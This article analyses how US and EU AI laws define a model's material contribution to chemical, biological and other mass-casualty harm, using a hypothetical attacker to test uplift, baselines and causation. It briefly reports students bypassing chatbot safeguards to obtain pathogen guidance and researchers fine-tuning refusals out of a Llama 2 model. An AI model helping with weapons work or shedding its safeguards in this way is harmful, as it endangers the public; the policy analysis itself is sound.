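# How laws define an AI model's material contribution to mass-casualty harm

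## What a law on AI and weapons has to define

Governments in the United States and Europe regulate AI models partly because a model might help someone carry out an attack that kills or injures many people. Legislators worry most about attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The rules apply mainly to developers, the people or companies that train the models (EU law calls them "providers"), and chiefly to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computation. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act has a lower default threshold of 10^25. A US executive order, since revoked, and a California bill that the governor vetoed preceded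 the state laws.

A law on AI and weapons has to define how much help from a model counts as a material contribution. It could not sensibly ban all help, because a model that can teach chemistry will teach some that a poisoner could use, as a school textbook does. The state statutes use the phrase "materially contribute" but never define it.

### Uplift, and a running example

People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using a model, compared with not having it. A model gives no uplift by reciting a fact that the person would have found in ten minutes with a search engine. It can give a good deal of uplift without revealing anything secret, though, if the person would otherwise have got lost and given up.

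It is easier to show that a model helped someone than to show uplift, meaning that it helped more than other available tools would have. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to test whether they could help untrained people make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had worked around the safeguards, and the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and given guidance on producing them. In its analysis of the bill that became SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited the exercise as a sign that models could lower barriers. But no group of students tried the task with only a search engine, so the exercise doesn't show how much the chatbots added.

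An invented case illustrates the legal difficulties. A person without scientific training uses a model for months to plan a chemical release. Every fact the model supplies exists in some public source, but the model selects the relevant facts, puts them in order and corrects the person's mistakes. The release seriously injures sixty people and kills nobody. The person's chance of success was 3% with the model and would have been 1% with web search alone. No real investigator would have such exact figures, but using them here keeps the discussion on the legal questions.

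### Five choices in every definition

A definition of dangerous help has to specify the degree of help, the baseline, the reference actor, the harm threshold and the causal link to the developer. If drafters leave any of these undefined, a regulator or court will have to define it.

Drafters have measured the degree of help in at least two ways. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used a standard based on how far a model lowers the barrier to obtaining or using a weapon. SB 53's standard is based partly on whether the assistance is "expert-level", which describes the quality of the help rather than its effect on the user. The same help can therefore rate differently under the two standards. In the example, the model tripled the attacker's chance of success, but a chemist reading the transcripts might judge its help to be no better than a patient lab technician's.

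How much a model helps someone is measured against a baseline of what that person could have done or learned without it. After vetoing California's earlier bill, the governor commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts. The group recommended that policymakers consider "marginal risk", which means asking whether models bring risks beyond those society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned that a search engine might point someone towards reading about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can synthesise the reading and guide the person through the work.

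The American state laws set a baseline by excluding harm or risk that comes from information already available to the public. Such a clause must define carefully what counts as public. If the answers of last year's models counted, each new model would show little uplift over its predecessors, even as the danger from all of them grew. California and New York avoid this by counting only information available from sources other than foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models.

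The same answer may be useless to a professor and decisive for a beginner, so a definition also needs a reference actor, meaning the kind of person the model is assumed to be helping. The executive order named "non-experts". California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used an "ordinary person" in its public-information exclusion, and that choice changed the baseline. The LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* points out that public information could still fall outside the exclusion if an ordinary person could not reasonably get at it. A chemist can get at a fact in an obscure technical journal, but it is much less clear that an attacker without that training could.

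The harm threshold is the number of casualties or amount of damage at which a definition begins to apply. The unit matters as much as the number. A threshold of fifty deaths would exclude the example, but a threshold of fifty people dead or seriously injured would include it. The term "mass casualties", with no figure, might or might not include it. Drafters must also decide whether to add up the harm from separate incidents or to require, as the state laws do, that the harm arise from a single one.

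The last element to define is the causal link between the developer and the harm. The developer's model gave answers over several months to a person who chose to commit a crime that injured sixty people. Drafters can base the definition only on what the model is capable of, or they can include what the company contributed by developing or releasing it. If they include the company's contribution, they also have to deal with the law of causation.

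### Causation in plain words

Courts have long handled cases in which the defendant's wrongdoing was remote from the injury. Their basic test is whether the wrongdoing was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. For example, a defect in a car is not a but-for cause of the driver's broken ankles if the crash was violent enough to break them in any car.

The test fails when two forces act at once and each would have been enough alone. The harm would have happened without either one, so the test would treat neither as a cause. California's civil courts therefore ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor, meaning that it played a real and more than trivial part. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the standard instruction for jurors, the factor need not be the only cause. But unless two forces were each enough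 alone, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The California Supreme Court has held that even a very minor force counts as substantial if it does cause harm. Under the companion instruction on multiple causes, *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because somebody else was also to blame.

The notes to the main instruction define "conduct" as the culpable act or omission, not everything the defendant did. Someone who sues a developer for leaving out a safeguard must therefore compare the attack with what would have happened had the safeguard been there. Uplift instead compares the attack with what would have happened with no model at all. A developer whose model gave an attacker great uplift might therefore still win the case, because the attacker would have got around the safeguard anyway. The plaintiff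 must also show that causation is more likely than not, which is difficult when the attack was improbable even with the model's help.

But-for causes go back indefinitely, so courts limit which ones count. They usually do this by foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of this kind. California criminal courts use a similar test, in which jurors consider whether an injury was a "natural and probable" consequence of the act (Judicial Council of California, *CALCRIM No. 240. Causation*).

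A later crime by somebody else can also break the chain of causation, and lawyers then call that crime a superseding cause. Under *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the California civil instruction on this defence, the defendant has to prove, among other things, that another person committed a criminal act after the defendant's own conduct. Both facts are obvious in the example, but they do not settle liability, because many courts hold that a defendant cannot escape liability for an intervening act that was reasonably foreseeable. The criminal-law treatise chapter *§ 14.03 Proximate Cause (or "Legal Cause")* says that calling foreseeability the "linchpin" is a slight overstatement, but that it weighs heavily. For third-party misconduct more generally, *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires, among other things, conduct that a reasonable person would find "highly unusual"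 or extraordinary.

A company that has tested whether its model helps with chemical weapons, and published the thresholds it uses to judge the results, will have trouble arguing that it did not foresee such misuse. Better safety work creates a fuller record of what the company foresaw, but it is also the company's best evidence that it took care.

### Why "material" has no fixed meaning

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, opens by defining sixteen terms. "Material" is not one of them, although the Act uses the word and its variants throughout. A risk must be "material", and a model must "materially contribute" to harm. Developers may not make "materially false" statements, and must explain any "material modification" of their safety frameworks. The word cannot mean quite the same thing each time. It presumably refers to how likely or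 serious a risk is, to a share in causing something when applied to a contribution, and to whether a falsehood would matter to a reader when applied to a statement.

Other branches of law define "material" in different ways. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a case about a worker who fell ill from dust, Lord Reid in the House of Lords treated any contribution above the trivial as material. By that low standard, the months of selecting and correcting in the example are surely enough. If "materially" means something closer to "importantly", a developer could answer that the attack still had a 97% chance of failing with the model's help, and that it succeeded mostly through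 luck. That answer seems weak, since the same could be said of nearly any help with a difficult crime, but the statutory text does not rule it out.

This kind of vagueness is sometimes deliberate. California's courts have also never defined "substantial factor" precisely, and have repeated the view that it is "neither possible nor desirable to reduce it to any lower terms". Jurors can still apply the term because they are judging an event that has already happened. An engineer has less information when deciding in advance whether a model's help would be material.

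### Three uses of a definition

Similar wording about dangerous help from an AI model may determine which models a law covers, trigger a duty, or assign liability, depending on where it appears in the law.

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government if they were developing a "dual-use foundation model", which it defined partly by dangerous capability. Developers can't easily know before training whether a model will meet that definition. The order therefore used computation thresholds until the Commerce Department set technical conditions. These were 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The state laws rely on computation for coverage from the start. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's coverage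 definitions and, in doing so, to consider how far people can tell before training whether the law will apply to them.

Once a law covers a model, the language about weapons and casualties triggers duties. An ex ante duty is a duty to assess or reduce a risk before any harm happens. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. SB 53 is less strict. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to follow what they publish. Under both, developers have to forecast harm. In the example, the developer would have at best an estimate like the 1% and the 3%, with no actual injuries to count.

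The texts differ sharply on ex post liability, which is legal responsibility imposed after harm has happened. SB 1047 would have reserved its heaviest penalties for violations that caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under the amended RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only when a company fails to publish or report required information, makes false statements or departs from its own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act but keep their existing remedies, so the sixty people in the example would have to bring an ordinary injury claim and prove causation.

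### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 7 February 2024: Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California. Both houses have passed it by 29 August, and Governor Newsom's veto appears under 29 September in the bill history kept by FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).
- 1 August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply a year later, on 2 August 2025.
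- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.
- 29 September 2025: SB 53 becomes law in California, a year to the day after the veto. It takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in June; the dates are in the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
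- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs an amended RAISE Act, which closely tracks SB 53, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).
- June 2026: Executive Order 14409 creates a federal category of "covered frontier models", with voluntary oversight and no licensing.
- 6 July 2026: Governor Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315, the third state law, as reported in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended Act.

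## US Executive Order 14110: lowering the barrier for non-experts

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied its reporting requirement to "dual-use foundation models". In arms control, "dual-use" describes technology with both civilian and military applications. The order did not ban building or releasing such models, though it also directed several agencies to study the risks.

### Which models the definition covered

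The definition in the Federal Register first requires that the model be "trained on broad data" and "applicable across a wide range of contexts". The model must also generally use self-supervision, which means learning by predicting hidden or upcoming pieces of the data, without labels added by people. It must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numerical values that are set during training and determine the model's output. A small program that only designs proteins would fall outside the definition, even if it could greatly help an attacker.

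AI researchers often use "foundation model" without any parameter count, according to the *Glossary* of a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. The order's phrase "tens of billions" of parameters is also vague. In the report's *Background* chapter, NTIA treated ten billion as the minimum.

The remaining requirement is that the model show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the national economy or public health, or that it "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. Paul Scharre explained the reason for this alternative in a 2023 note for his Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying it afterwards may cost a few hundred. Companies often train their models to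 refuse dangerous tasks, and somebody else can cheaply train the refusals away. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, cites researchers who did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 without spoiling its performance.

A model meets the definition even if users receive it with "technical safeguards that attempt to prevent" them from exploiting the dangerous capability. A developer therefore could not avoid the definition by training a model to refuse. In the example of the chemical attacker, it would not matter whether the model answered freely or the attacker tricked it into answering.

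"Easily modified" probably also covers a model that lacks dangerous knowledge until someone adds it. For example, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, somebody had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The order does not say for whom the modification must be easy. An engineer can easily do a few hundred dollars' worth of further training, but a person who needs a chatbot's help with basic chemistry may not be able to.

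### The weapons clause

The definition lists CBRN weapons as one example of a serious risk. The clause describes a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use them. The other examples are automated cyberattacks and evasion of human control. The words "such as by" introduce all three, so the list is illustrative. A model that could greatly help a trained weapons chemist but not a beginner would not fit the CBRN clause, yet it could still meet the general test of a serious risk to security.

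The order probably focuses on non-experts because they far outnumber experts, so a model that makes up for missing training enlarges the pool of possible attackers. But the order never defines "non-expert". Someone who left school at sixteen is plainly one. A pharmacist, or a biology graduate who has never handled a dangerous pathogen, is harder to classify. If the term means anyone without experience of weapons work, it covers nearly every scientist in the country.

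Section 4.2 of the order, which sets out the reporting duty, describes the danger differently. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the testing guidance the order called for, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on lowering the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors". This wording omits the word "substantially" and doesn't mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also refers to non-state actors instead of non-experts, and some non-state actors have expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists among its members. A model that helped only such chemists would not lower any barrier for non-experts.

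The verbs in the weapons clause are joined by "or", so help with a single stage is apparently enough to satisfy it. As NTIA pointed out, design information may not be the hardest thing for an attacker to get, because producing the agent still takes skill and laboratory equipment. Read literally, the clause would cover a model that made design much easier for beginners but left them almost as far from a working weapon as before. A regulator concerned with actual attacks would want to know how much easier the whole process of making and using a weapon had become.

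### No baseline, no measure, no casualty figure

"Lowering" implies a comparison, but the order doesn't name the baseline. In the running example, the attacker's chance of success is 3% with the model and 1% with web search. Suppose it would have been 0.1% with no outside help and 2.5% with a chatbot released the year before. The model then multiplies the attacker's chance by 30 compared with no help, by 3 compared with web search, and by 1.2 compared with the older chatbot. The thirtyfold increase is surely substantial, but the 1.2-fold increase probably isn't.

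Even with web search as the agreed baseline, the order doesn't say how to measure whether a model "substantially" lowers the barrier. If a thousand people like the attacker tried, about ten would succeed with web search and thirty with the model. Twenty extra chemical attacks would be grave, but a developer could reply that the barrier still stopped 970 of the thousand. The chance of success may also not be the right measure, because a barrier could equally consist of time, money or the risk of detection, and a model could reduce one of these without changing the others.

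The clause also doesn't say how many people a chemical weapon must be able to hurt, although the phrase "serious risk" suggests that the drafters had large harms in mind. The definition concerns what a model can do, so a model could meet it without any attack having happened. The sixty serious injuries and the absence of deaths in the example are therefore irrelevant. The order has no exclusion for public information, so the developer could not rely on the fact that everything the model told the attacker was already in public sources. That fact could matter only if the barrier were measured against what non-experts can do with public sources, and the order doesn't say what baseline to use.

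The model in the example fits the clause fairly well, if it is large enough. The attacker was a non-expert, the help concerned the use of a chemical weapon, and a threefold increase over web search strongly supports "substantially". One attacker's success would still be weak evidence, since the clause refers to non-experts in general and this one may have been lucky. Meeting the definition created only a duty to report, so the developer would owe the injured nothing under the order. Until NIST issued its guidance, the tests that the order specifically listed for reporting did not include any on chemical weapons.

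### Computation as a stand-in for capability

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models. The companies had to describe their training plans and security, say who held the model's weights (its parameters, which are enough to run a copy), and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The interim thresholds for reporting were 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models.

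The order required owners to report a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations, but under seventeen minutes to reach the biological threshold of 10^23. The biological threshold was therefore low, and it fitted awkwardly with the definition. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences may not count as "trained on broad data", and may have far fewer than ten billion parameters. The drafters seem to have set this threshold to cover models that their definition would leave out.

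The main objection is that the amount of computation used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous its outputs are. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST, accepts that more computation, data or parameters can improve performance. But it calls these quantities rules of thumb with "limited precision" and an uncertain relationship to misuse risk. For example, an enormous model trained only on weather records would cross the threshold but would not help someone planning a poisoning.

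That kind of error does little harm under a reporting duty, because a company that reported a harmless model would lose some staff time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated in September 2024 that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced. It estimated that its planned survey would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were fifteen.

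Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error. NTIA argued that the discussion should include sufficiently capable biological design tools "of any scale", because they might create new information, whereas a chatbot mostly passes on what already exists. The 10^23 threshold only partly addresses this, since it doesn't cover specialised tools trained with less computation. BIS also acknowledged that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If a chatbot of September 2024 had made chemical weapons much more accessible to beginners, its developer would probably not have had to report on it.

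Defenders of the threshold can argue that it was meant for the next generation of models and would cover them at the planning stage, when no capability test is possible. The order also told the department to update the conditions regularly, but people could disagree about whether an update should raise or lower the threshold. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. BIS expected more companies to cross the threshold as the technology advanced and observed that updates might limit how many did, which implies raising it.

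### The proposed reporting rule

On 26 January 2024, Commerce surveyed the companies it had identified. That September, it proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. Every quarter, companies would notify BIS of large training runs planned for the next six months. BIS would then send them questions about security, test results and ownership of the weights, which they would have 30 days to answer.

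The operative text of the BIS proposal covered "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations. Its introduction said the rule was intended for dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions, which sounds like a test of both capability and computation. BIS copied the 2023 definition of "dual-use foundation model" almost word for word, including the sentence on safeguards, but used the term only for the questions that would follow a notification. A developer would therefore have had to notify BIS about the weather model, but not about a smaller model that was excellent at teaching people to make nerve agents. A separate survey covered models trained on biological sequences.

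Counting operations is easier than measuring uplift, but it still needs rules. BIS proposed that multiplying two numbers and adding a third in a single step should count as two operations. Without this rule, two companies could report figures for identical training runs that differed by a factor of two. BIS also proposed counting later fine-tuning as training, so a company could not stop counting when the first and largest stage ended.

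BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the President collect information about industry's capacity to support national defence, so most of the reasons it gave in the Federal Register concern the armed forces' need for AI that is available, reliable and secure. The last is that hostile states or non-state actors might use a model to develop weapons. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule when the order was revoked.

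### "Marginal risk" in the NTIA report

The order also required a study of models whose weights anyone can download. A developer who releases weights cannot take them back or see what people do with them. The resulting NTIA report, published in July 2024, supplied the kind of baseline that the definition lacked.

In NTIA's *Background*, the agency set out a test of "marginal risk", meaning the risk that open weights add to what already exists. It had three conditions, and a risk had to meet all of them to count:

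- The risk is greater from dual-use foundation models with open weights than from those with closed weights.
- It is greater from dual-use foundation models than from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the definition.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

Suppose the developer in the example had released its model's weights. The attacker's chance is 3% with the model and 1% with web search, so the model passes the comparison with other technology. But if a closed commercial model or an older open model would also have given the attacker a 3% chance, the open weights added no marginal risk, even though the sixty people would be just as badly injured.

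This makes some sense, because NTIA had to decide whether open weights needed restrictions of their own. If open and closed models are equally dangerous, restricting only the open ones achieves little. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. The test is misleading when used to decide whether a model is dangerous at all. Each release may add little danger beyond the last while the total grows, as can also happen under a public-information exclusion that counts older models' answers.

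NTIA admitted that the test also has a timing problem. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model's weights might arrive only after the weights are public. NTIA concluded that there was not yet enough evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government build its ability to monitor the field and keep the option of restricting future models.

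According to NTIA, no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, offered uplift for CBRN weapons beyond information on the internet. The same chapter describes the comparison between open models and search engines as unclear, so the claim seems stronger than its evidence. If it was right, and the internet was the proper baseline, then no model satisfied the weapons clause at the time. Yet NTIA called Mixtral 8x7b, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, a dual-use foundation model without pointing to any dangerous capability. NTIA's *Glossary* treats "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while conceding that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities. In practice, the agency applied the label to large general-purpose models whether or not they could help anyone build a weapon.

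### NIST's draft guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute came closer to making the definition usable. The second draft of its misuse-risk guidance, in January 2025, repeated the 2023 wording and covered only the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. The second draft put more emphasis on marginal risk and added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

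The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that developers write "threat profiles" before training. A profile identifies who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and what harm would follow. It therefore describes a particular kind of person instead of an undefined non-expert. The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of the harm, compared with what the attacker could do using tools already available to them. Those tools include existing AI models, so this baseline, like NTIA's, rises as new models are released.

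The draft also describes "uplift studies", in which people attempt a task with a model's help. In one version, novices use the model to carry out safe laboratory procedures that resemble dangerous ones. This tests whether a model lowers the barrier for non-experts much more directly than counting operations does. But the guidance was voluntary, and the institute did not say how large an improvement would count as substantial.

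### Revocation, and what survived

NIST announced the draft guidance on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service). Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of the month, required White House advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the revoked order. The draft guidance did not lapse automatically, because it also rested on a statute and an October 2024 presidential memorandum. Its comment period ran until 15 March.

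The 10^26 threshold, the most easily measured part of the order, was meant to stand for the danger the order described, and it lasted longest. The California and New York laws adopted it, as did a short-lived federal export control on model weights. Neither state adopted the lower threshold for biological models, and neither defines catastrophic risk by what a non-expert could do.

### Federal texts of 2025 and 2026

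Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, the day SB 53 became law in California. The bill would create a federal programme for testing advanced AI systems, and its threshold is again 10^26 operations, according to the legislative tracker Quiver Quantitative. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Under the 2023 order, the Commerce Department could change the technical conditions by itself. The bill would give Congress more control, but the threshold would be hard to revise as training methods improve.

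The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes incidents involving "a risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary", a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government. "Weaponization" could mean using an AI system to make a weapon, or turning the system itself into one. The phrase doesn't specify how much help counts, or the baseline for measuring it. The bill also focuses on people who are hostile to the United States, rather than people who lack skill. The attacker in the running example had no scientific training, which was central under the 2023 order, but the attacker's motive would matter more under this bill. A person with a private grudge against an employer is not obviously an adversary of the government, even after injuring sixty people.

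President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, focuses instead on cyber capabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies are to identify "covered frontier models" by testing these capabilities through a classified benchmarking process. The order left the term for agencies to define by 1 August 2026. Companies may volunteer their models for a government review of up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A purely cyber-based test would not cover a model that could guide a beginner through a chemical attack but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow.

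Representative Nathaniel Moran's draft AI Incident Reporting Act (U.S. Congress, 2026) covers capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" offensive cyber operations. Applied to chemical weapons, the word "accelerate" would cover a model that saved an attacker a material amount of time, even if the attacker would have succeeded without it. It is much less certain that such a model lowers a "barrier of entry", because the attacker had already got past that barrier.

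## California's SB 1047: harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, while Executive Order 14110 was still in force. The federal order described dangerous models by how much they lowered the barrier to a weapon. The final version of SB 1047 focused instead on the damage, which it called "critical harm", and required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause or materially enable it. Earlier drafts were closer to the federal approach, and the changes between drafts explain much of what is unclear in the final text.

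The duties applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. A model also counted if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts, which would rise with inflation.

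### What counted as a critical harm

In the enrolled bill, which is the version that went to the governor, the California Legislature listed four kinds of critical harm:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties";
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives "precise instructions" for them;
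- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a sufficiently serious crime if a human did it;
- other "grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

A covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

The bill never gave a number for "mass casualties". The word "casualties" normally includes the injured, so the sixty people in the running example could count even though nobody died. It is less clear whether sixty is a "mass". Emergency planners often use "mass casualty" for an incident with more victims than local services can handle, and sixty poisoned people might overwhelm a rural hospital but not the hospitals of Los Angeles. A court might also look for guidance in the $500 million threshold, though nothing in the bill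 connects it to "mass casualties". US agencies value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, so $500 million corresponds to fewer than fifty deaths. They value the prevention of a serious injury at much less, so on that approach the example would probably fall short.

The weapons clause required mass casualties and had no dollar threshold as an alternative. If someone contaminated a business district with radioactive material, and the clean-up cost $2 billion but nobody was hurt, only the catch-all for comparable harms could apply. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, had asked for the weapons clause to cover property damage too. It also wanted to remove the $500 million threshold, which it thought developers would find extremely hard to assess in early testing. Both requests appear in the Senate Judiciary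 Committee's analysis for an April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The legislature adopted neither, although it later added mass casualties as an alternative to the dollar figure for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct.

Some critics feared that an attorney general could stretch the catch-all to cover political misinformation. The words "grave" and "comparable severity" would have made that difficult. An attorney general would more plausibly have used the catch-all for a chemical attack that fell just short of mass casualties. A court would probably have resisted this too, because it would have made the threshold in the weapons clause nearly meaningless.

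Only the cyberattack clause required "precise instructions", so for weapons, general coaching could be enough if it materially enabled the harm. This matters in the example, where the model mostly selected facts and corrected mistakes.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

Senator Wiener's original bill of February 2024, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), relied on the term "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" if they had no covered model to use.

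This was close to a definition of uplift. It had a measure (difficulty), a degree ("significantly") and a baseline. In the baseline, the attacker has search engines, textbooks and any AI model too small for the law to cover, but apparently no covered models from any company. A developer therefore could not have defended a dangerous release by pointing out that a competitor's covered model was just as dangerous.

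Under the February bill, developers had to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination", meaning they could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Developers who could make the determination avoided most of the bill's duties. In April, legislators renamed it a "limited duty exemption", as the California Legislature's marked-up text shows. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that developers only had to decide whether they could make the determination. Those who could not, which the committee expected to be most of them, could still train their models if they put safeguards in place first.

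The exemption and the comparison were both removed from the bill in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that, because of the comparison, the bill might not cover a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, since the model's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". According to the committee, Wiener and the bill's sponsors had meant the comparison to address information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee's amendments therefore covered harms that a model "caused or enabled", but excluded those resulting from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

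The knife example is a good argument against using the comparison for autonomous models, because when a robot attacks people on its own initiative, there may be no human attacker whose task the model has made easier. It is a poor argument when applied to weapons, since there is such a person and the comparison is the right test. The committee could have kept the comparison for weapons and dropped it only for autonomous conduct.

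The change simplified the bill. The February text had defined "critical harm" by referring to the list under "hazardous capability", and then switched between the two terms. The June text used one term throughout, and it plainly covered harm done by a model itself. But it no longer specified how much a model had to help, or what baseline to measure that help against. The new exclusion depended on whether the information was available from other public sources, not on how hard the attack would have been without the model. In the running example, the model tripled the attacker's chance of success, so under the February text there was a strong case that the attack would have been "significantly more difficult" without it. Under the June text, the developer could probably have won by arguing that every fact was public.

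The Assembly committee called the exclusion "imperfect". It worried that AI companies would receive protections like those of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for much of what their users post. It also noted that information found online might have originally come from another advanced AI model. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording. By 22 August, legislators had added "materially" before "enabled" and rewritten the exclusion (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*, 2024).

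At least one clause still lacked the word "materially". It covered testing procedures and required developers to evaluate the risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. The omission looks like an oversight, and it would seldom have mattered, because the bill defined a harm as "critical" only if a covered model had caused or materially enabled it.

### What an ordinary person can find

The final exclusion covered harms from information that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models. The reference to sources partly addressed the committee's worry about AI-written material. An answer available only from a chatbot did not count as public. But if someone had copied the answer onto a website, a court would have had to decide whether the source was the website or the model.

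The words "ordinary person" caused a longer dispute, because they could leave some published information outside the exclusion. In negligence cases, the ordinary person has common knowledge, such as that ice is slippery, but knows little about biochemistry. If such a person could not have found or understood a fact in the specialist literature, a developer might be liable for a model that repeated it, even if any university library held the same information. Critics saw this as unfair to AI companies. They argued that a brilliant lecturer can post videos on bioengineering without being liable when one viewer in a million misuses them, and that a model that explains the same material as well should be treated the same way.

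Some supporters accepted the reading and defended the result. They argued that if a beginner couldn't understand the literature because of its jargon, and a model explained the jargon, the model may have contributed to the attack. They also thought a chatbot was more like a private tutor than a lecturer, and that the police would want to investigate a tutor who spent months answering a student's questions as the student worked towards a weapon.

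Other supporters denied that the exclusion was so narrow. The test was whether an ordinary person could access the information, and people can access a great deal that they do not already know. The permitted sources included AI models too small for the law to cover. As those models improved, they would make almost everything in print accessible to almost everyone, which would automatically widen the exclusion.

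The disagreement is about whether "accessible" means obtainable or usable. An ordinary person who can download an open-access toxicology paper but can't understand it has access only in the first sense. The phrase "publicly accessible" would by itself have kept classified reports and company secrets outside the exclusion, so a court would look for something that "by an ordinary person" adds. It might require that an ordinary person could use the information, or only that they could find it with reasonable effort. A thesis that exists only on paper in one foreign library is public, but an ordinary person has no reasonable way to reach it. The reading based on effort seems slightly better because it gives every word a purpose and keeps most journal articles inside the exclusion, though the critics were right that the text did not guarantee it.

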